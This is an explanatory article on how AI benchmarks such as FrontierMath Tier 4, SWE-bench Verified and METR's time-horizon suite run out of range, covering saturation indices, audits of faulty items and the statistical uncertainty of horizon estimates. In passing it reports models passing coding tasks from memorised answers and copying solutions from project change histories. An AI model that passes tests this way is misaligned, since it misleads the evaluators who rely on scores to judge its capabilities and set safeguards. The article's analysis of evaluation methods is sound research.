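# Measuring AI capabilities beyond the ceiling of existing benchmarks

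## What it means for a test to run out of range

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give different models the same problems and compare their scores. The comparison works only if the problems are easy enough for the models to solve some and hard enough for them to fail others. AI models have improved so quickly that many benchmarks are no longer hard enough, and people who need to know what the newest models can do have had to look for other methods.

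FrontierMath Tier 4 ran out of range within fourteen months of its release. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, released it in July 2025 as a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent some weeks on a small investigation in their own field and turned the result into a question that a computer can mark, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site also known as QbitAI. The report puts the best score at launch at about 5%. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3% for the top model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 0% for most other leading models. The two figures differ by less than one problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, two of the 50 problems had been published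 as samples and models were scored on the other 48, so 6.3% is three problems.

Scores on that original set then rose. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13% for GPT-5 Pro, its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's next flagship, gives a score of 97.6%.

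That last figure comes from a corrected set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, which left 43, of which 41 count towards the score. A model that reasons correctly about a faulty problem can still be marked wrong, so a test's attainable maximum, the highest score a perfect solver could get, is often below 100%. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right as first posed, the attainable maximum would have been 62%. Some of the jump from 38% to the scores of mid-2026 may therefore be due to the corrections, but they can't account for much of the whole rise, from 3 problems solved to 40.

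Astra's score also raises a question of trust, because OpenAI reported it, paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems originally scored. An earlier model's results are mildly reassuring, though they don't settle the matter for Astra. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, which is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce.

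Even if 97.6% is exactly right, the test can show very little about the next, stronger model. Astra's score corresponds to 40 problems out of 41, so its successor can gain only one problem, whether it is slightly or enormously better at mathematics. Luck alone could supply that problem. A model with an independent 40-in-41 chance of solving each problem would get a perfect score in more than a third of its attempts at the whole test. Later in September OpenAI released a cheaper model that, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work. Artificial Analysis, which compares models across many tests, placed it one point below Astra in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). If such a model happened to solve all 41 problems, it would rank above Astra on Tier 4, but the ranking would not show that it was better at mathematics.

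### Ceiling, floor and saturation

An item is one question or task in a test, and a suite is a set of tests or tasks that researchers run and report together. The ceiling of a test is the highest level of ability at which it can distinguish between models. For a model above the ceiling, the result is only a lower bound on its ability.

Tests also have a floor, the lowest level of ability at which they can tell models apart. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0% on Tier 4 in July 2025, so the test could not rank them. The score at the floor can be above zero. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%.

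A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the attainable maximum and differ by no more than chance would produce. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions and judges nearly half of 60 benchmarks saturated. It uses the term "stagnation" for cases where the best models cluster well below the maximum. Stagnation may come from the models, noisy scoring, or a flaw in the test, and a new kind of model may score well above the rest. The zeros of July 2025 fit this description. By September 2026, the models in OpenAI's table ranged from 73.2% to 97.6% on the corrected set. An evaluator who had mistaken the early cluster for saturation would have discarded a test that had another year of use.

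A test is not saturated just because models match human performance on it. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, models can reach the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

Tier 4 probably did not meet the strict definition of saturation in September 2026, although 量子位 reports that Epoch AI declared it saturated. Epoch AI did so because Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, which meant that each problem had been solved by at least one model in at least one attempt. This can happen without any single model getting a perfect score. Claude Opus 5, at 73.2%, was ten problems behind Astra, a gap too wide to be explained by luck, so Tier 4 could still rank the models below Astra. It had run out of range for Astra and the models that came next, which are usually the ones people most want to measure.

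Every score also measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Epoch AI's harness for FrontierMath lets the model run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each and ends the attempt after a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

### The curve behind a score

To see why scores flatten near the top, give each model a number for its ability and each item a number for its difficulty, on the same scale. A standard assumption is that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

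chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve, a stretched S that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of solving the item is 50%, and one more unit of ability raises it to 73%. A model three units above the item has a 95% chance, and one more unit raises it only to 98%. On a test of 41 equally difficult items, the first improvement adds nine or ten solved problems and the second adds about one, though the gain in ability is the same. Real tests mix easy and hard items, which stretches the steep part over a wider range of abilities, but the curve still flattens once ability is well above the difficulty of the hardest items.

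A test item narrows the estimate of a model's ability most when the model is about equally likely to succeed or fail. Statisticians call this narrowing the item's information. An item that every model solves provides almost no information about their abilities.

Where do the difficulty numbers come from? Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that grew up around human exams, estimates abilities and difficulties together from the record of who solved what. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, took a different route for its best-known measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set the difficulty of most tasks by timing people. A measured attempt by a skilled person is a human baseline, and the team collected more than 800 of them, 2,529 hours of work in all, from professionals in software engineering,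 machine learning and cybersecurity. The difficulty of a task is then the logarithm of t, the average time that successful people took (a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). The curve becomes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here β sets how steep the curve is for a given model, and h is the model's time horizon, which the researchers want to find. The time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. When a task's length t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

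If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1 with natural logarithms, its odds of success on a task are h to t, where h is the horizon and t is the task's length. Its odds are two to one, or 67%, on a one-hour task and four to one, or 80%, on a half-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon. The real models that Kwa and colleagues tested were similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

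A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes the person who set the baseline, not the time the model spends working. It also does not mean that the model can be relied on for every shorter task.

A time horizon can run into the same trouble as Tier 4, even though it has no maximum score. As Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to estimate the 50% point. The longest tasks in METR's suite take people about 30 hours. Once a model completes many of those, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in early 2026, few failures remain to bound the estimate from above.

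### Why people measure past the ceiling

A saturated test has not necessarily failed. Akhtar and colleagues note that if it was a good test of some task, saturation means models can now do the task. People keep measuring after that because they have decisions to make about the models above the ceiling, and what they need from a measurement depends on the decision.

Someone choosing between two new models needs only a ranking. A test can provide one if it has items on which the models differ, even if it doesn't measure how far either model's ability extends. If both models solve every item, the test can't rank them, but adding a modest number of harder items can make ranking possible again.

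Measuring the rate of progress requires more than ranking models, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Determining whether the pace has changed since then generally requires both a lower and an upper bound on the newest model's time horizon. A lower bound alone can show a speed-up if it lies above the old trend line. If it lies below the line, the true value could be on either side, so progress could have sped up or slowed down.

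The most demanding purpose of a test is to show that a dangerous ability is absent, which requires an upper limit on what the model can do. Many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities, so a test result can determine how tightly a company must guard a model. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score is good evidence that the ability is there, and OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its own risk framework for cybersecurity. But the score can't show that Astra's skill stops short of some still more dangerous level. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to older vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months.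 Astra scored 39% on that version, and its failures there give some evidence about the limits of its skill.

Failures put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings so that it kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Treating 7.8% as the model's limit would have understated the score it could reach by a factor of about five.

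Evaluators can extend the range of measurement in several ways. The most direct is to add harder tasks and establish their difficulty, usually by having skilled people attempt them. Evaluators can also replace pass-or-fail marking with graded scores or open-ended goals, or set problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 open conjectures, of which Astra resolved 3%. A test that models already pass can still separate them if evaluators also measure how reliably or how cheaply each model passes. And where many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model can put all the results on one scale, so that harder tests can compare models that easier tests no longer separate.

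## How to tell that a test has reached its ceiling

Suppose two models score 92% and 94% on a test of 200 items. The better one failed 12 items, so a stronger successor may have room to improve. To check, an evaluator first works out what a perfect solver would score, then tests whether the top models differ by more than chance, and then examines whether the remaining failures come from model errors or flaws in the test.

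### The attainable maximum

If correct answers are marked wrong on ten of the 200 items, a perfect solver scores 95%. The better model, which got 188 items right, is then two items short of the highest achievable score instead of twelve.

Finding faulty items takes expert time, so auditors often start with the items that good models fail. These usually include any item that rejects correct answers. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. Hidden tests written for the original human fix then check the change. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three engineers reviewed each candidate problem. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

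OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

That figure overstates the error rate of the whole test, because OpenAI chose its sample based on failures, and faulty problems cause failures. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, though the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362. If correct answers to those 82 always failed, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

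In practice the maximum is less exact than this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later release of the software. When a model scores above the supposed maximum, either the auditors have overcounted the faults or the model has been exposed to some of the answers.

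OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports its later audit of that test. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731), and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken therefore applies to the whole test, but it could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

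The best model had already scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, above the maximum of about 70% that one might infer from the share of broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Faults lower the maximum only when they make correct answers fail. Lenient tests inflate scores, and an audit that starts from failures will miss them.

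In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, 42% of the set in total. Its earlier check of a random subsample had found errors in only about 1 in 20 problems. A random subsample should give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, so the earlier reviewers probably overlooked errors in the problems they checked.

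Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed similar. Faulty items had lowered every model's score, so the old scores were a fair guide to which model was better, but not to how close the best ones were to the ceiling.

### Whether the top models differ

In the 200-item example the two models are 2 points apart. The standard error of the difference is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce between two equally good models. If the results are treated as independent, it is

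√((0.92 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 200) = 0.0255, or about 2.55 points.

By convention, a gap between two scores counts as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 5 points here. No successor could beat either model by that much on this test, because a perfect score of 95% is only 3 points above the weaker model's score and 1 point above the better one's.

The calculation treats every failure as partly due to chance, even failures on the ten faulty items, which nobody can pass. On the 190 sound items, the models score 96.8% and 98.9%, a gap of 2.1 points with a standard error of about 1.5. Removing the faulty items makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to tell the models apart.

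Comparing the two models item by item makes the estimate of the gap more precise. Because both models took the same items, an evaluator can set aside every item that both passed or both failed, which removes the ten faulty ones. On the sound items, the weaker model failed six and the better one failed two. If the better model's two failures are among the weaker model's six, the models differ on four items, and the better model passed all four. The standard error then falls to about 1 point, which makes the 2-point gap look just large enough to count as a real difference.

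With so few items, though, counting the disagreements directly is safer. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. Four tosses all land the same way one time in eight, so four disagreements that all favor one model are weak evidence that it is better. Six tosses all land the same way one time in 32, which meets the usual standard of less than one in 20. If the two models failed entirely different items, pairing would help much less, because the better model would be right in six of the disagreements and wrong in two.

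The same count shows where the ceiling is. A perfect solver would beat the weaker model on six items and lose on none, which is enough to show that it is better. It would beat the stronger model on only two items, and if two models were equally good, both items would favor the same model half the time. The test can therefore still measure improvement over the weaker model but not over the stronger one.

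Models that tie on one test can still differ in capability. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares public scores, most of them reported by the developers. The top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turned the comparison of top models into a single number that anyone can compute from a public leaderboard. Let s₁ be the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score, and n the number of items. The index is built in three steps:

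standard error of the gap = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = e^(−R²)

When the top five scores are close together compared with the noise, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score was 99.2% and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, which gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues describe an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high.

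The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had almost no measured noise. This treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if there were only about 22. With the usual formula, the index would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation, even though the 1-point gap would still be within the range of chance. When the researchers applied the usual formula to all their benchmarks, the order stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

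The index also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored around 79%. A high index can therefore mean that scores have stagnated rather than that the test is saturated.

### What 60 benchmarks have in common

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks. Most came from 61 reports by large AI developers. Others came from highly cited papers or were added to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The researchers analysed 14 properties of the benchmarks, including age, size, language, answer format, who wrote the items, and whether the test was public. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 for which it was very high.

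Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with more items less so. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks from the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but it was more consistent in a regression that accounted for the other properties. The effect of size comes partly from the formula. If a benchmark had four times as many items and every score stayed the same, an index of 0.7 would drop to 0.49.

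Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding about what makes a benchmark last, but the body includes the caveat that age still confounds the comparison, because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older. Multilingual benchmarks also seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

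Private test sets gave no clear protection against saturation either, and Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone. The evidence is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would only fall from about two to one, a difference that chance could easily hide. Secrecy is also meant to stop models from learning the answers.

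A study of this kind can show which properties correlate with saturation, but not that changing one of them would make a benchmark last longer. For example, benchmarks with documented faults were more often saturated, but they were also older. Models may have learned to exploit the faults, early benchmark makers may have been less careful, or people may have had more time to find faults in older tests. To test whether keeping items secret delays saturation, researchers could publish a random half of a pool of items and see which half stops distinguishing between models first.

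### Whose failures remain

Once evaluators know roughly where the maximum is, they need to examine the best models' failures one by one. The SWE-bench Verified audit shows two faults to look for. In 35.5% of the 138 problems audited, the tests demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make a program called pyreverse recognise Python's type hints, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a fix for three, so models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two.

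Reviewers do not always agree on whether a task is broken. On SWE-bench Pro, the human engineers were more likely than the AI agents to call one broken, and they more often found several faults in the same task. An evaluator should therefore report the highest attainable score as a range. A failure can also come from the test's setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 of the 500 problems that Epoch AI has validated on its own systems.

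Successes need checking too, usually by reading the record of what the model did. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID. If models passed some tasks from memory, the top scores no longer measure coding ability alone.

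### Repair, retire or keep

Repairing a test makes sense when the faults are in the wording or the marking and the questions without faults still separate the best models. Repairs can take little work. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the marking program, so Epoch AI only had to re-mark saved answers. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI reran that one problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

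Repairing a test makes its scores more accurate but does not necessarily leave more room for models to improve. In the 200-item example, replacing the ten faulty items with sound ones of similar difficulty would raise the maximum to 100%. The better model would probably pass nearly all of the new items, so its successor could still gain only two or three. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected FrontierMath on the day Epoch AI released it. Making more room requires harder items. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that these become ever more expensive as models improve, because fewer and fewer people can write them. They assumed in their model how steeply the cost rises and did not measure it.

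If models have learned a test's answers, better marking will not help, and it is safer to retire the test. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

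A test that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for weaker or cheaper ones. About 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are fixes that an experienced engineer could make in under an hour, according to Epoch AI, so the benchmark can still test simple code changes. Epoch AI keeps it on its site but labels it "Flawed". But smaller models may have learned from the same public code, so their high scores also need some independent support.

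Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers, when they design a test, also set the rules for revising or retiring it. Otherwise a developer can wait for the results and then look for faults only in the tests where its own model did badly.

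## How large the error becomes near the edge of the range

Time horizon estimates can keep rising after the tasks have become too easy, so the warning sign is a growing margin of error. A short calculation shows how fast the margin grows.

### The information in a set of tasks

The arithmetic is easiest with task lengths on a scale of doublings, so that a two-hour task sits one step above a one-hour task. On that scale, METR's curve becomes

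P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the chance of success, and b is the slope per doubling of task length. As before, h is the horizon and t is the task length. When b = 0.5, each doubling of task length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.65.

To fit the curve, a statistician looks for the h that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. Each result pulls the estimate of log₂ h up or down. A success pulls it up with a force of b(1 − P), and a failure pulls it down with a force of bP. If the model has a 95% chance on a task, a success hardly moves the estimate. A failure moves it 19 times as much, but failures are rare. The variance of the pull is b²P(1 − P), and this is the task's information about log₂ h. For independent tasks the information adds up:

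information = b² × the sum of P(1 − P) over all tasks

standard error of log₂ h = 1 / √information

Take 20 independent tasks, all of the same length, and a known slope of 0.5. If the tasks are exactly as long as the model's horizon, P(1 − P) is 0.25 for each of them and the information is 0.25 × 20 × 0.25 = 1.25. The standard error is 0.89 doublings. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 1.75 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4. For a model with a true horizon of 16 hours, shorter tasks give these results:

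| Length of the 20 tasks | Chance of success | Expected failures | Standard error (doublings) | 95% interval, each way | Tasks needed to match the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 10 | 0.89 | factor of 3.4 | 20 |
| 1 hour (4 doublings shorter) | 88% | 2.4 | 1.38 | factor of 6.5 | 48 |
| 15 minutes (6 doublings shorter) | 95% | 0.9 | 2.10 | factor of 17 | 111 |

Judging by the last column, using short tasks would save time. People would need about 28 hours to complete 111 quarter-hour tasks once each, compared with 320 hours for the 20 long ones. In theory, an evaluator could measure a 16-hour horizon using only tasks of 15 minutes or less.

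### Why real intervals are wider

The bargain fails because nobody knows the slope. Suppose a model solves 88% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.5 its horizon is 16 hours. With a slope of 0.4 it is 32 hours, and with 0.6 it is 10. The evaluator has to estimate the slope from the same results as the horizon, and this multiplies the variance of the horizon estimate by

1 + (m / s)²

where m is the average distance in doublings between the tasks and the horizon, and s is the standard deviation of those distances, both weighted by P(1 − P). If the tasks lie evenly on both sides of the horizon, m is zero and the unknown slope costs nothing. If all the tasks have the same length, s is zero and the data can't fix the horizon at all (unless it happens to equal that length). In between, the cost can be steep. With ten tasks two doublings shorter than the horizon and ten tasks six doublings shorter,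 a known slope of 0.5 would give an interval of a factor of 5.7 each way. If the slope is unknown, the factor is 34.

Real tasks aren't independent either. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and a family can hold up to 20 similar tasks. In one family, the tasks are to build crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can build a small one is more likely to manage a larger one. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of tasks in a family and r is the correlation between their results. If the 20 tasks in the top row of the table came in five families of four, with a correlation of 0.5, they would carry as much information as eight independent tasks. The interval would widen from a factor of 3.4 to a factor of 6.8.

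Repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the error much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another hundred attempts at a task that the model always fails wouldn't help estimate its chances on a different task of the same length.

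METR allows for all this with a hierarchical bootstrap. The procedure draws task families at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, and refits the curve to the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

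The interval from the simple formula also has the wrong shape near the edge, because it extends equally far up and down on the scale of doublings. Suppose again that there are 20 one-hour tasks and the slope is known to be 0.5. A model that solves 18 tasks has an estimated horizon of 21 hours, and one that solves 19 has an estimated horizon of 59 hours. For the model that solves 19, the formula gives an interval of about 4 to 960 hours. A more careful method includes every horizon that would not make the observed results too improbable. Its interval runs from about 7 hours to more than 3,000, and it has an upper limit only because the model failed one task.

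### When a model solves everything

Once the twentieth result is also a success, no failure remains to limit the estimate. A longer horizon always fits the data better than a shorter one, so the best estimate is infinite.

An evaluator can still get a finite number by adding an assumption, such as a prior, which is a statement of which horizons seemed plausible before the test. Suppose the prior is a bell curve on the scale of doublings, centred on one hour, with a standard deviation of two doublings. After 20 successes on one-hour tasks, the most probable horizon is 19 hours. If the standard deviation is four doublings, it is 82 hours. The test results are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the prior. Regularisation, a penalty that the fitting program applies to extreme values, works in much the same way, but is easier to overlook because it is often a default setting.

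The successes do set a lower bound on the horizon. A model with a 50% chance on each task would solve all 20 less than once in a million tries. How far the bound lies above one hour again depends on the slope. With 95% confidence, the horizon is at least 12.5 hours if the slope is 0.5 and at least 3.5 hours if it is 1.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

No model yet solves every task in METR's suite, but METR's recent intervals are lopsided in the same way. METR noted in January 2026 that the error had previously been about a factor of two in each direction. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or a factor of 2.7 down and 4.2 up. METR attributed the high upper limit to a shortage of test data, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

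Later that month METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models became clearly narrower, but by February METR was already calling the larger suite nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an initial estimate of about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task in the suite could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end of that interval, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate.

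The upper end of 66 hours is somewhat doubtful, since no task in the suite takes people more than about 30. Some of the bootstrap's random draws leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed. In those draws, the fitted curve is still above 50% at the longest tasks, so the point where it crosses 50% depends on the shape that METR assumed for it. The lower end is much more reliable because the suite includes both shorter and longer tasks.

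On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, gave its horizon only as at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported, so the result is good evidence of a long horizon. It doesn't show that Mythos Preview's horizon is a third longer than Opus 4.6's, because 16 hours is a lower bound and Opus 4.6's 12 hours is an estimate whose interval extends far above 16 hours.

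### The regularisation mistake

The March correction concerned a penalty of the kind just described. METR's program was supposed to find the horizon and slope under which each model's results were most probable. Until 3 March 2026 it maximised something slightly different:

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results, weighted here so that each task from a large family counts less. β is the slope for natural logarithms, so b is about 0.69 times β. The second term penalises steep slopes, and all the fitted curves were a little too shallow.

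A penalty on the slope also changes the horizon, because the curve still has to match the model's success rate on the tasks in the middle of the suite. For a strong model that rate is high, and a shallower curve falls from it to 50% at a longer task length. In the earlier example of a model that solves 88% of one-hour tasks, reducing the slope from 0.5 to 0.45 lengthens the horizon from 16 hours to 22. For a weak model the 50% point is at tasks shorter than those in the middle, so the same penalty shortens its horizon.

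In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR reported that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that of Opus 4.6 by about 17%. The 80% horizons had generally been too short, and correcting them made more difference for earlier models. METR kept the penalty in its code but changed its setting from 10 to 100,000, which makes its effect negligible.

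### How much the choice of curve matters

In the same note, METR tested how other reasonable choices would have changed the results. In one experiment, it changed Opus 4.6's record so that the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

The cause is in the tails of the logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks that models occasionally fail. A failure with a predicted probability of one in a thousand counts ten times as heavily against the fit as one with a predicted probability of one half. The fitted curve therefore has a shallower slope, which makes these failures more probable but also moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

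METR tried 11 alternatives that reduce this sensitivity in different ways:

- One gives all models the same slope, so that a few odd results can't flatten a single model's curve.
- Another limits the chance of success to 99.5% even on the easiest tasks. A variant of it also lets repeated attempts at a task share a common chance of success, which can differ from the curve's prediction.
- Two replace the logistic curve. The Cauchy curve has much thicker tails, and the Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats a failure like a death.
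- Two more fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which gives near-certain predictions less influence.
- The remaining four use no formula for the curve. They are local linear regression, a smooth curve that can only fall, a jointed line that can only fall, and a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon estimates vary by a factor of about 1.5 across methods, and the 80% estimates by a factor of 2. Across recent models, the alternative methods lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The table gives Opus 4.6's horizons under five of the methods. Most of the uncorrected values are approximate because they were calculated from the corrected values and percentage changes that METR published.

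| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected for errors in human times | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's standard) | 12.0 h | 1 h 10 min | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 h | 1 h 17 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 h | 1 h 36 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 1 h 8 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min |
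| Local linear regression | – | 1 h 7 min | no stable estimate | 1 h 23 min |

To see which method fits best, METR left out one task family at a time and predicted the model's results on it from all the others. The logistic curve with one slope for all models did best on both of METR's error measures. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 30% below the published one. Several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well, so the test doesn't clearly show which is best, but it suggests that the suite is too small to estimate a reliable slope for each model.

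The corrected columns allow for errors in the human times that set the task lengths. METR added simulated errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to times without error. The correction brings the four 50% estimates within about an hour of one another, but all four rely on the same extrapolation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When METR added about as much error as it thinks the times already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers the recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

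The largest single change came from removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Without them, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Nearly all of the effect comes from a few eight-hour machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had.

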